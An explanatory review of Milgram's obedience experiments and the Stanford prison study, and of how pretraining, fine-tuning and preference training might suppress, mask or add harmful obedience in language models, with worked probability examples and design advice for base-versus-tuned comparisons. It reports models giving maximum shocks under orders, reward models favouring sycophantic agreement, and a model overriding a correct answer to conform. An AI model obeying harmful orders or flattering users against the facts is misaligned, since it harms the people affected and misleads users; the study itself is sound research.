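# Base Models and Safety-Trained Assistants in Experiments on Power and Obedience

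## The human experiments, the training stages and three possible answers

A base model is a large language model that has only learned to predict text. Companies rarely sell one in that state. They train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly and refuse to help with harm. The result is an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. This further training is called post-training, and a model that has had any of it is called a tuned model.

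Since the early 2020s, researchers have put language models through versions of well-known social psychology experiments, including those on obedience to authority and the abuse of power. Some models carry out cruel orders, and some behave cruelly when they play a character with power over another. The source of this behaviour is much harder to identify. A base model has learned from a huge amount of human writing about cruelty and submission and can reproduce both. Post-training might remove these behaviours, hide them until something brings them out, or add a readiness to defer to authority that the base model lacked. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of what people did in the original experiments, which is less settled than textbooks suggest, and of what each stage of training changes.

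### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, reported on 40 men between 20 and 50 who had answered an advertisement for a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met a second apparent volunteer, a 47-year-old accountant who worked for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist.

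The teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on what looked like a shock generator, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher got a real 45-volt shock beforehand, which helped convince him that the generator was real. In this version, the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

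When a teacher balked, the experimenter responded with up to four scripted prods, in order. He first politely asked the teacher to go on, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and the teachers knew they could keep the $4.50 they had received whatever happened.

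Twenty-six of the 40 subjects continued to 450 volts, an obedience rate of 65%. The obedience rate is the share of subjects who carry out the last harmful order in the series. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who defied the experimenter, five refused to go beyond 300 volts, four stopped after one more shock, and five stopped between 330 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and the most pessimistic expected 3% to reach the end.

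The men who obeyed were often distressed. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Subjects protested and still complied, so a subject's complaints are poor evidence that he is about to stop. The same seems to be true of language models. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 models in the teacher's place, and models kept giving shocks while expressing distress.

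### How much the setting matters

The 65% obedience rate comes from one of the 23 conditions Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed, but the rate varied widely between conditions.

| What Milgram changed | Reached 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch; the participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
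| Two fellow teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner in another room, no cries (the 1963 version) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the building to the participant and a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
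| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level, with no orders | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is probably the most useful one for thinking about models. With the same machine, the same learner and the same wrong answers, almost nobody went to the top of the scale when no one told him to. The 1963 result therefore didn't measure a general appetite for hurting people. In another condition, which the pooled figure leaves out, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to go on, and all 20 participants stopped. So obedience in people can be separate from cruelty, and an experiment that gives a language model orders measures something different from one that gives it power and observes what it does.

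Results from individual conditions call for some caution, because each condition had only 20 or 40 participants and Milgram added conditions as ideas came to him. Haslam and colleagues addressed this by coding every condition on 14 features and fitting one statistical model to all of them. Eight features predicted obedience, including how directly the experimenter gave orders, whether he looked like a legitimate authority, and how close he and the learner each were to the participant.

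Ethics rules now prevent anyone from repeating the full procedure. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, review the partial replications, of which the best known is Jerry Burger's, published in 2009. Burger stopped every session just after 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out in the version he copied. He chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone on to the end. In Burger's study 70% continued past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable condition, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures are not obedience rates in the sense above, since nobody had the chance to reach 450 volts, and comparing Burger's 70% directly with Milgram's 65% would be a mistake. One of Burger's results also sits awkwardly with the table: participants who watched another teacher refuse obeyed as often as those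 who did not. (Milgram used two refusing teachers and Burger one, which may be the reason.)

Other replications suggest a similar overall level of obedience. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used Burger's method in Poland in 2015, and 90% of their participants complied fully. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a replication in which people were as willing to follow harmful orders from a woman in authority as from a man.

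### Why the participants went on

Milgram's explanation was that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. Participants' responses to the prods count against this explanation. Uzelac and Yang cite work by Burger and two colleagues in which participants became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful, and work by Alexander Haslam and colleagues in which appeals to the goals of science kept people going while plain orders did not. The rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose.

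Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz dispute that explanation. They listened to 91 interviews that participants gave straight after their sessions. According to the British Psychological Society, they found little sign of engaged followership, and most participants doubted that anyone had come to serious harm. If that is right, much of the "destructive obedience" was people going along with something they half suspected was staged. Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data reported the opposite in Scientific American. When Milgram told participants the truth and asked what they had believed, they overwhelmingly said they had thought the shocks were real. Milgram's 1963 paper also supports this, since participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But people who have just pressed a switch marked 450 volts have reasons to give either answer, so the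 interviews can't settle what they believed.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2026 reanalysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy that examines participants' conduct rather than the interviews. They used 136 full recordings from four conditions close to the standard one. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever, and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants did this properly throughout. On average, 48.4% of their shock sequences contained at least one violation, compared with 30.6% for participants who eventually quit, counting only the sequences before they stopped complying. The most common violation among the obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was screaming,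 which almost guaranteed another wrong answer and another shock.

Some of that gap may reflect how long people stayed. Violations rose steeply once the protests grew louder and remained high after the learner fell silent, and obedient participants spent more of their sessions in those later stages. Still, the recordings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people were carefully serving science. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules made the situation coercive. Pihlakas and Dagohoy interpret the same finding in nearly the opposite way, as a sign that the 65% may understate how willing people were to keep giving shocks. We can't tell from the recordings which interpretation is right, because they show only what people did.

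The counts of how many of Milgram's participants obeyed are fairly solid, but researchers disagree about how to explain the participants' behaviour. Partly for that reason, it is unclear whether a language model that presses every switch resembles the obedient majority in any deeper sense than doing what they did.

### The Stanford prison study

The study usually cited on abuse of power is much less reliable. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his team at Stanford University turned a basement into a mock prison and randomly assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo explain in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that they had screened a larger group of volunteers for a "normal" sample, so that existing personality traits could not account for the outcome. The guards humiliated the prisoners, some prisoners appeared to break down, and Zimbardo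 ended the planned two-week study after six days. Textbooks have long presented this as proof that a role and a uniform are enough to make ordinary people cruel.

The archives of the Stanford Prison Experiment contain evidence of a good deal of coaching. Thibault Le Texier began studying them in 2014 for a planned documentary and later interviewed about half of the participants. He ended up writing a book about how the team had manipulated the experiment, according to Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025). *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) lists instructions to create fear, arbitrariness and powerlessness, including details such as blindfolds and strip searches. It also points out that the published conclusion treated the guards' aggression as a natural result of wearing the uniform.

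In his reply to critics, *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo denies that the guards received detailed instructions, but he concedes that he told them to produce boredom, frustration and fear. He also quotes his student warden telling a reluctant guard that every guard had to be a "tough guard". His better argument is that all the guards had the same briefing, yet only one or two on each shift grew steadily crueller, and some treated the prisoners decently to the end. Instructions to be tough don't explain why one guard invented a sexual humiliation on the fifth night. But the argument also weakens the textbook lesson, because the guards all had the same role too, so the role wasn't enough to make them cruel either.

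Later prison studies produced conflicting results. Zimbardo cites an Australian study from 1979 that compared several prison regimes and attributed hostility mainly to the regime. In the BBC Prison Study, televised in 2002, nobody coached the guards. Lönnqvist writes that coercion failed to take hold and the participants organised themselves more equally. Zimbardo dismisses the study as reality television whose participants knew their families would be watching.

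None of this gives a human rate of abuse to compare a model against. Base models have also learned from the many textbooks and websites that repeat the dramatic version of the Stanford study. If a base model makes the guard cruel when it continues a prison story, it may be reproducing that famous account, and the guards in that study had been told to be tough.

### From base model to assistant

A model might be given the prompt "The experimenter says that the experiment requires you to continue. The teacher looks at the switch marked 300 volts and". How it responds depends on how far its training has gone.

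In *pretraining*, the model processes trillions of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nothing in this process marks an answer as good or bad. The resulting base model continues the prompt as such a text might plausibly continue. In one sample the teacher presses the switch, in another he stands up and leaves, and in a third the passage turns into an exam question about Milgram. If someone draws a hundred samples, the share in which the teacher presses the switch describes how characters behave in likely texts.

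*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller collection of example instructions with good answers. A chat template now surrounds the prompt with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The tuned model treats the sentence as a user's request. It might finish the scene, ask what the user would like, or explain the historical experiment. If the examples include refusals, it also learns when to refuse and how to word a refusal.

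*Preference training* starts from several answers to the same prompt. Suppose that in one answer the teacher presses the switch and in another he insists on checking on the learner. A human rater or a judge model picks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more probable, usually while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a separate model trained to predict the raters' choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers. The result depends heavily on what the raters reward. A rater who is looking out for harm will favour the teacher who stops, while one who is checking whether the assistant did as the user asked might favour the teacher who presses the switch.

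Many developers add *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The shock prompt has no correct answer for a computer to check, so this stage doesn't train on it directly. But a model rewarded thousands of times for finishing long tasks might keep going through a list of word pairs because the list isn't finished.

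In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. Recent pretraining text also contains many conversations with existing assistants, so a new base model may imitate an assistant's refusals before any post-training. Both make it harder to separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

### Three accounts of what post-training does

The *suppression account* holds that safety training works as intended. Raters mark down cruel and harmful answers, training makes such answers less probable, and the change carries over to new settings. The *masking account* holds that the change is shallower. Post-training teaches the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, but leaves what it learned about other characters largely in place, so a role prompt (text telling the model to act as a given person, such as a guard) or a long interaction can bring the old behaviour back.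 According to the *added-deference account*, raters reward answers that follow instructions and accept corrections when no harm is apparent, and a model could learn from this to defer to whoever seems to be in charge. This possibility is uncomfortable if engaged followership is the right explanation of Milgram's results, because engaged followership means adopting another person's goals and working towards them, which is close to what developers want from an assistant.

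| Account | Base model | Tuned model, ordinary use | Tuned model with a role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Abuse and harmful obedience appear about as often as in similar human text | Much rarer | Still much rarer |
| Masking | The same | Much rarer | Returns to roughly the base model's level |
| Added deference | Some submission to authority | More submission than in the base model | High when the role is a subordinate's or an authority gives the orders |

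Suppression and masking predict the same results in the first two columns, so comparing a base model with its tuned version in ordinary use can't separate them. That takes a role prompt or some other change of setting. The base model must be given the same role, because playing a guard may make any model crueler. Testing the added-deference account also requires the base model. Suppose an assistant obeys to the last switch in 80% of runs. If its base model does so in 90%, post-training reduced obedience but left much of it in place. If the base model does so in 40%, post-training increased obedience. A study of the assistant alone can't distinguish these cases, because the result is 80% in both.

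Different accounts could hold for different behaviours in the same assistant. It could refuse to shock a learner whatever role it is given, write a sadistic guard when a user asks for a prison drama, and drop a correct arithmetic answer because the user mentions being a professor. If the base model shocked the learner, produced the sadistic guard and gave less weight to the professor, then training would have suppressed the first behaviour, masked the second and added deference in the third.

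## What preference training does to the probability of a harmful act

If preference training works perfectly, a formula simple enough to work through by hand gives the probability of each response after training, based on the responses' probabilities before training and the rewards they earn. Depending on the rewards, training can produce suppression, masking or added deference.

### The formula

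The trained model should earn a high reward, but it shouldn't drift so far from its starting point that it stops writing sensible text. The usual way to combine these aims, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse, is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt and y is a response to it.
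- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. In the examples below, the starting model is the base model.
- π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a number that is higher for responses that raters prefer.
- E[…] is the average over the responses that the model in training gives.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they move apart.
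- β is a positive number that sets how heavily drift counts against the model.

Without the KL term, the best possible model would give the highest-scoring response every time and nothing else. With it, the solution takes a few lines to derive, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. So r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) must have the same value for every response, and solving for π gives the optimum, π⋆:

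π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If we compare two acts, a and b, Z(x) cancels:

π⋆(a|x)/π⋆(b|x) = π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x) · exp(Δr/β)

Here Δr is the reward for a minus the reward for b. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(Δr/β), whatever the odds were before.

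If the base model can produce an act, no finite penalty can reduce the act's probability to zero, because exp(Δr/β) is always greater than zero. Only an absolute ban can do that, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a target that multiplies the probability of any text containing a curse word by zero.

The fact that a harmful act keeps a tiny probability after preference training is poor evidence for the masking account. With a penalty of −3 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about one in ten trillion. Even if some prompt made the base model abusive 99.9% of the time, the tuned model would be abusive less than once in a billion samples. The important questions are how large the penalty is relative to β and whether it stays that large when the setting changes.

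### A worked example with a prison guard

In this invented example, β = 1 and a base model continuing a prison story writes the guard as abusive with probability 0.30, firm with 0.50 and kind with 0.20. Raters give abuse a reward of −3 and the other two 0. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the weight on abuse falls from 0.30 to 0.015, while the other two weights stay the same. Dividing each weight by the new total, 0.715, gives 2% abusive, 70% firm and 28% kind.

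Suppose a role prompt describes the guard as brutal, and the base model given that prompt writes abuse with a probability of 80%. Training with the same penalty lowers the probability to 17%. If raters mind cruelty less in fiction and penalize it by only 0.5, the probability falls only to 71%.

| Invented case | Abuse in base model | Reward for abuse | Abuse in tuned model | Training multiplies the odds by |
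|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prison story | 30% | −3 | 2% | 0.05 |
| Brutal role prompt | 80% | −3 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Brutal role prompt, lenient raters | 80% | −0.5 | 71% | 0.61 |

Someone who tested only the tuned model would see abuse jump from 2% to 17% and might well conclude that the role prompt had unmasked something. But training cut the odds of abuse by a factor of 20 in both cases. That is suppression, and the increase comes entirely from the prompt. The third case is masking, because there the training itself has nearly stopped working. This is why the base model needs the same role prompt, and why researchers should compare odds rather than percentage points. (A net reward of −1 takes a rate of 65% down to 41% but a rate of 99% only down to 97%, though the multiplier is the same.)

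The example gives all abuse the same reward, but real raters would score some abusive scenes higher than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that whether training makes a type of behaviour more common depends on the average of exp(r/β) for that behaviour, not on its average reward. A few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose 95% of the abusive scenes earn −3, but 5% are so vividly written that they earn +1. The average reward for abuse is still −2.8. With β = 1, abuse falls from 30% to 7% instead of 2%, and about three-quarters of what is left is the vivid kind. With β = 0.25, which gives the reward more weight, abuse rises to 54%, so raters who dislike cruelty on average could still end up with a crueller model if they score a few cruel scenes very highly.

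### The obedience case

Raters have reasons to reward obedience, but not abuse. A hypothetical base model that obeys 65% of the time, the same rate as in Milgram's 1963 version, has odds of obeying of 65 to 35, or about 1.86. With β still at 1, a net reward of +1 for following orders raises the odds to about 5.05 and the obedience rate to about 83%. A net reward of −1 lowers the rate to about 41%.

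These figures treat obedience as a single choice, but a Milgram subject faces 30 switches. If the base model is equally likely to continue at each one, an overall obedience rate of 65% means a 98.6% chance of continuing per switch. A net reward of −1 at every switch lowers that chance only to 96.2%, but the overall rate drops to 31%. With −3 at every switch, fewer than one run in a thousand reaches the end, while −3 on a single overall choice would leave 8%. A long experiment can therefore make a modest reluctance look like firm refusal. It could also have the opposite effect if pressing each switch makes the model more likely to press the next, which the assumption of equal chances ignores.

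Whether the net reward for following an order is positive or negative is an empirical question. Some evidence comes from sycophancy, a milder form of submission that Shapira and colleagues define as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score.

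The researchers then tested whether this difference predicts behaviour by sampling several responses from a tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. On most prompts, the reward model favoured correcting the user.

The result makes it plausible that preference training rewards going along with people, without anyone intending it. Raters might prefer an agreeable answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. However, obeying an experimenter who orders an electric shock is very different from agreeing with a user who is wrong about a trivia question.

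### How one formula gives all three accounts

The suppression account follows if harmful acts earn a strongly negative net reward in every setting, including when the model is playing a role and late in long conversations. The masking account follows if the penalty is strong in ordinary requests but close to zero elsewhere, such as in fiction a user requested. The added-deference account requires a positive net reward for doing what an authority asks.

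These conditions can all hold in the same training run. A rater might give −3 to a response that describes shocking a real person, −0.5 to the same act in a story, and +1 to a response that carries on with a tedious list of word pairs when told to. The Milgram procedure includes both the shock and the list, so a tuned model's obedience rate would depend on which of them affects the reward model's score more. The formula only turns rewards into probabilities, so it can't settle which account is right. Whether safety training removes cruelty or only hides it depends on what raters reward and where, and the answer could differ between two assistants trained by the same method.

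### Why the answers become less varied

Preference training also tends to make a model give much the same answer every time. One cause is a small β, which magnifies small differences in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate that with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as probable. The effect on an invented base obedience rate of 65% is large well before β gets that small:

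| β | Obedience if orders earn +0.1 | Obedience if orders earn −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 20% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |

(Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so values of β aren't comparable between reward models that use different scales.)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the minority's preference has almost no effect on the model's output. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other, the reward difference is only 0.04 under the standard model of how rewards produce choices. With no KL term, the optimal model always gives the majority's response. With β = 0.01 and an evenly split starting model, the optimal model gives that response 98% of the time.

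A larger β causes a different distortion, because the tuned model retains the starting model's bias. If the starting model splits its probability between two responses 70 to 30, then with β = 1 the tuned model splits it 71 to 29, even though the raters were almost evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues show that these distortions remain even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Stopping training early doesn't remove them either, because the optimum that training approaches is itself biased.

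Measurements consistently show less variety in models' responses after preference training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 responses to each of 500 prompts by their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted each other. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied responses to the same prompt than models trained only with SFT. The loss of variety across different prompts was smaller.

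In obedience experiments, an extreme result is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference. Some of Milgram's 40 men obeyed to the end and others refused, but a tuned model that ran the same session 40 times might obey every time because raters had slightly preferred compliance. Forty runs of one assistant also can't stand in for 40 different people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) links the narrower range of tuned models' responses to their poorer predictions of human choices in multi-round games.

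### Where the formula fails

The formula describes an ideal form of preference training, and several parts of real post-training don't fit it.

SFT is a different optimization, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. If the guard is kind in every training example, the ideal result of SFT on those prompts is a guard who is never abusive, so the guarantee that no probability reaches zero doesn't apply. SFT usually comes first, and trainers then measure drift from the SFT model. In most systems π₀ is therefore the SFT model, and a comparison between the base model and the finished assistant combines the effects of SFT and preference training.

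In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT to give copies of a base model different degrees of preference for one US party's opinions, then trained them again on a balanced mixture, using either SFT or DPO. The second round of SFT removed the preference, while DPO left most of it in place. We would expect the DPO result from the formula, because balanced preferences give a net reward of about zero, and multiplying the odds by exp(0) = 1 changes nothing. If obedience behaves like political opinion, preference training with raters who are indifferent to obedience would leave the starting model's obedience unchanged.

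Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and some developers no longer aim for this optimum. According to Lambert, the recipes for recent Chinese models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. The formula is meaningless when β is zero, and the objective then has no term that preserves variety. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. The outcome then depends on the course of training as well as on the rewards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model with no penalty in which several answers earn exactly the same reward. The answer that was most probable at the start eventually takes all the probability. By analogy, if shocking the learner and finding a harmless way to finish the task earned the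 same reward, training could settle on whichever the model already did more often.

Imperfect generalization probably matters most for the three accounts. The formula assumes a correct reward for every prompt, but raters see only a sample, and few of them will have scored a 30-step shock experiment. For all other prompts the reward model has to extrapolate, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it is only a proxy for what people want, with errors that training can exploit. The tuned model must then apply what it learned to prompts that weren't in its training data. Liu and colleagues found that opinions shifted less on questions the training data hadn't covered. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that RLHF held up better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, but they measured the quality of summaries and answers, which may not generalize in the same way as restraint. If restraint generalizes poorly,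 the assistant could show masking by accident, because a penalty of −3 in ordinary chat could shrink to −0.5 in a prison simulation even if no rater had ever approved of fictional cruelty.

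## Giving the same experiment to a base model and an assistant

No published Milgram or prison experiment appears to test a base model alongside its own tuned version. One difficulty is that the two models need different prompts. A researcher can tell an assistant in a chat that it is the teacher and that the experimenter wants it to continue. A base model might add more instructions to that message, so the researcher has to write the whole experiment as a document that stops just before it describes what the teacher does.

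*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) presents the Milgram experiment as a document for a model to continue. The document opens as a record of a subject's actions, for example Ms. Wagner's, during a study of memory and learning. At each level, a program adds the voltage and the learner's response, and the model writes what Ms. Wagner does. A separate prompt then has the experimenter note whether she shocked the learner, and the program adds the scripted reaction. Changing the surname and title gives a new subject. However, Pihlakas and Dagohoy point out that the only model in this Milgram simulation was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Nobody seems to have used the document format to compare a base model with its tuned version.

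### Crossing the model with the format

Suppose a base model obeys to the end in 60% of runs written as a story, and its tuned version does so in 20% of runs written as a chat. Either the training or the change from story to chat may have caused the difference. To find out, researchers need to run both models in both formats. Running the tuned model in plain text shows whether it still obeys less often without the chat template. Running the base model inside the chat template shows whether the template's markers alone reduce obedience.

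These invented results all contain the same 60% and 20%:

| Base, plain text | Base, chat template | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 22% | 20% | Training reduced obedience in both formats |
| 60% | 25% | 55% | 20% | The template did most of the work, even without post-training |
| 60% | 58% | 55% | 20% | Training reduced obedience, but only inside a chat |

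The masking account predicts the last row if leaving the chat format counts as a change of setting, so the effect of format is partly a finding and not only a nuisance to remove. The middle row would be odd for a model that had never seen a chat, but recent base models have probably seen some.

Shapira and colleagues used this crossed design to study how well models predict human choices in games. Base models won 9.7 comparisons for every one they lost when each model had its usual format, 5.0 when both had plain text, and 5.3 when both had the chat template, so the difference in format can't explain their whole lead.

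The wording has to match too, because a story about "Ms. Wagner" and a chat addressed to "you" differ in more than their markers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addressed this by adding a condition in which the tuned model kept its chat template but got the same pronoun-free phrasing as the base model. *Hey, wait a minute* (2025) presented its dialogues to base models as two people speaking in quotation marks. That format is natural for a base model, but the effects of wording and template can't be separated unless the tuned model also gets the quoted version.

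In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) kept nearly everything else fixed. Each of their multiple-choice prompts ends with "Answer:". For the chat version, they put the question in the user's message and started the assistant's reply with that word. In both formats, the model's next word is the answer.

### Reading probabilities or judging text

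One way to measure obedience is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model judge whether the subject obeyed. The alternative is to end the prompt at a point where the next word should be "press" or "stop" and read the probability that the model gives to each. The estimated chance of pressing is then

p(press) / [p(press) + p(stop)]

Reading the probability of each answer takes only one pass through the model and no sampling. Yao and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to avoid using a judge model, which would add its own behaviour to the measurement. They also checked whether each model went on to write the answer with the highest probability. Every model did so in at least 98.5% of cases, except two base models that sometimes wrote no answer letter.

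The formula counts only the two valid answers, which is a problem if the model was likely to write something else. Aher and colleagues call the total probability of the valid answers the *validity rate*. With a probability of 0.54 for "press" and 0.36 for "stop", the validity rate is 90% and the formula gives a 60% chance of pressing. With 0.048 and 0.032, the formula also gives 60%, but the validity rate is only 8%. The true chance of pressing depends on how often the other continuations would have led to a press. From none of them doing so to all of them, the range is 54% to 64% in the first case but about 5% to 97% in the second, which makes the second 60% almost meaningless.

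Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on valid answers. Base models were very sensitive to how the prompt ended. The standard prompt ended with an unfinished data field labelled "decision", and base models put about 90% of their probability on valid answers. When the researchers replaced the field with a looser ending, the share dropped below 10%. The game was the same, but the base models had many more plausible ways to continue the text.

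Aher and colleagues chose the wording of their fixed-choice prompts by validity rate alone, before looking at what the simulated subjects decided. This way, they avoided rewriting the prompts until the results looked sensible.

In an obedience experiment, though, discarding invalid answers can remove refusals from the data. A tuned model that objects may write "I can't take part in this", which is invalid because it begins with neither "press" nor "stop". Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, nearly lost a main finding this way. The model refused to divide points between two groups in up to 24% of trials, depending on the condition, but the program initially counted these refusals as unreadable because it didn't recognize their curly apostrophes. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also found that a retry after a badly formatted refusal could lead the model to comply.

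Starting the assistant's reply for it only partly solves this problem. It gives a clear measurement, but it also removes the opening words in which the model would normally refuse. Losing them has little effect on a quiz but can greatly affect an experiment on obedience. A fair test therefore needs to measure the assistant both with and without the started reply, and a large difference between the two results would be informative.

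### Acting, predicting and reciting

A model that writes "the teacher presses the switch" could be *acting* (making its own choice as the subject), *predicting* what a typical person would do, or *reciting* what it has read about Milgram. The same 65% obedience rate would mean something different in each case.

A base model only continues text about a character, so how it acts is hard to distinguish from how it predicts the character would act. In an assistant, the two can differ. Aher and colleagues asked models to simulate people estimating quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. Ordinary people don't, so the models seem to have given the characters knowledge that the models themselves had. A tuned model asked to continue a Milgram transcript could similarly give the characters its own reluctance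 to cause harm. Someone comparing it with the base model might then mistake a change in how well the model predicts people for a change in how it acts.

A researcher can ask for each task explicitly. A model that is only predicting should give the same answer to "What does the operator do next?" and "What would most people do here?" In the games studied by Shapira and colleagues, asking models to predict what a human would do barely changed the comparison between base and tuned models. However, their main task was already prediction, so it is unclear whether this would hold when the tuned model responds as if the decision were its own.

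Recitation is easier to detect. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on tuned models in a two-by-two design. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which several people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the study. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83% of trials with Asch's lines and 39% with invented symbols. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group.

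A conventional replication that mentioned Asch would have found this model highly conformist, but the model didn't conform when the name was left out. The name may have prompted the model to reproduce a known result, or it may have worked as an implicit instruction to conform. Giving the model the wrong experiment's name could distinguish these explanations, but Bose didn't run that test.

Invented material can also reveal memory of specific content. With a prompt that named the study and described the subject as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with Asch's lines but only 4% with invented symbols. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% and 86%, so its behaviour depends much less on the familiar details. The Llama models made more mistakes on the symbols even without a group, which makes this comparison less reliable than it appears.

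### Contamination and test recognition

As with the Stanford study, a base model may reproduce the famous version of Milgram's experiment when a transcript mentions a learner, an experimenter and 450 volts. A tuned model might recognize the same details and refuse because it has learned that the story is a warning. The difference between their results would then come partly from how they respond to a study they both remember.

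Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario about harmful obedience for this reason. New material rules out word-for-word recall, but not memory of the general plot, in which an authority gives increasingly harmful orders and most people obey. Another of Bose's experiments tested how the wording of gains and losses affects choices. When the prompt named the study, gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect with invented scenarios than with the textbook one. Recall of the published figure can't explain that, but a learned expectation of how such experiments turn out could.

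Recent pretraining text contains assistant conversations, as well as synthetic text that developers generate on purpose. If a base model has already learned to refuse from this text, the gap between the base and tuned models will understate how much assistant training contributes.

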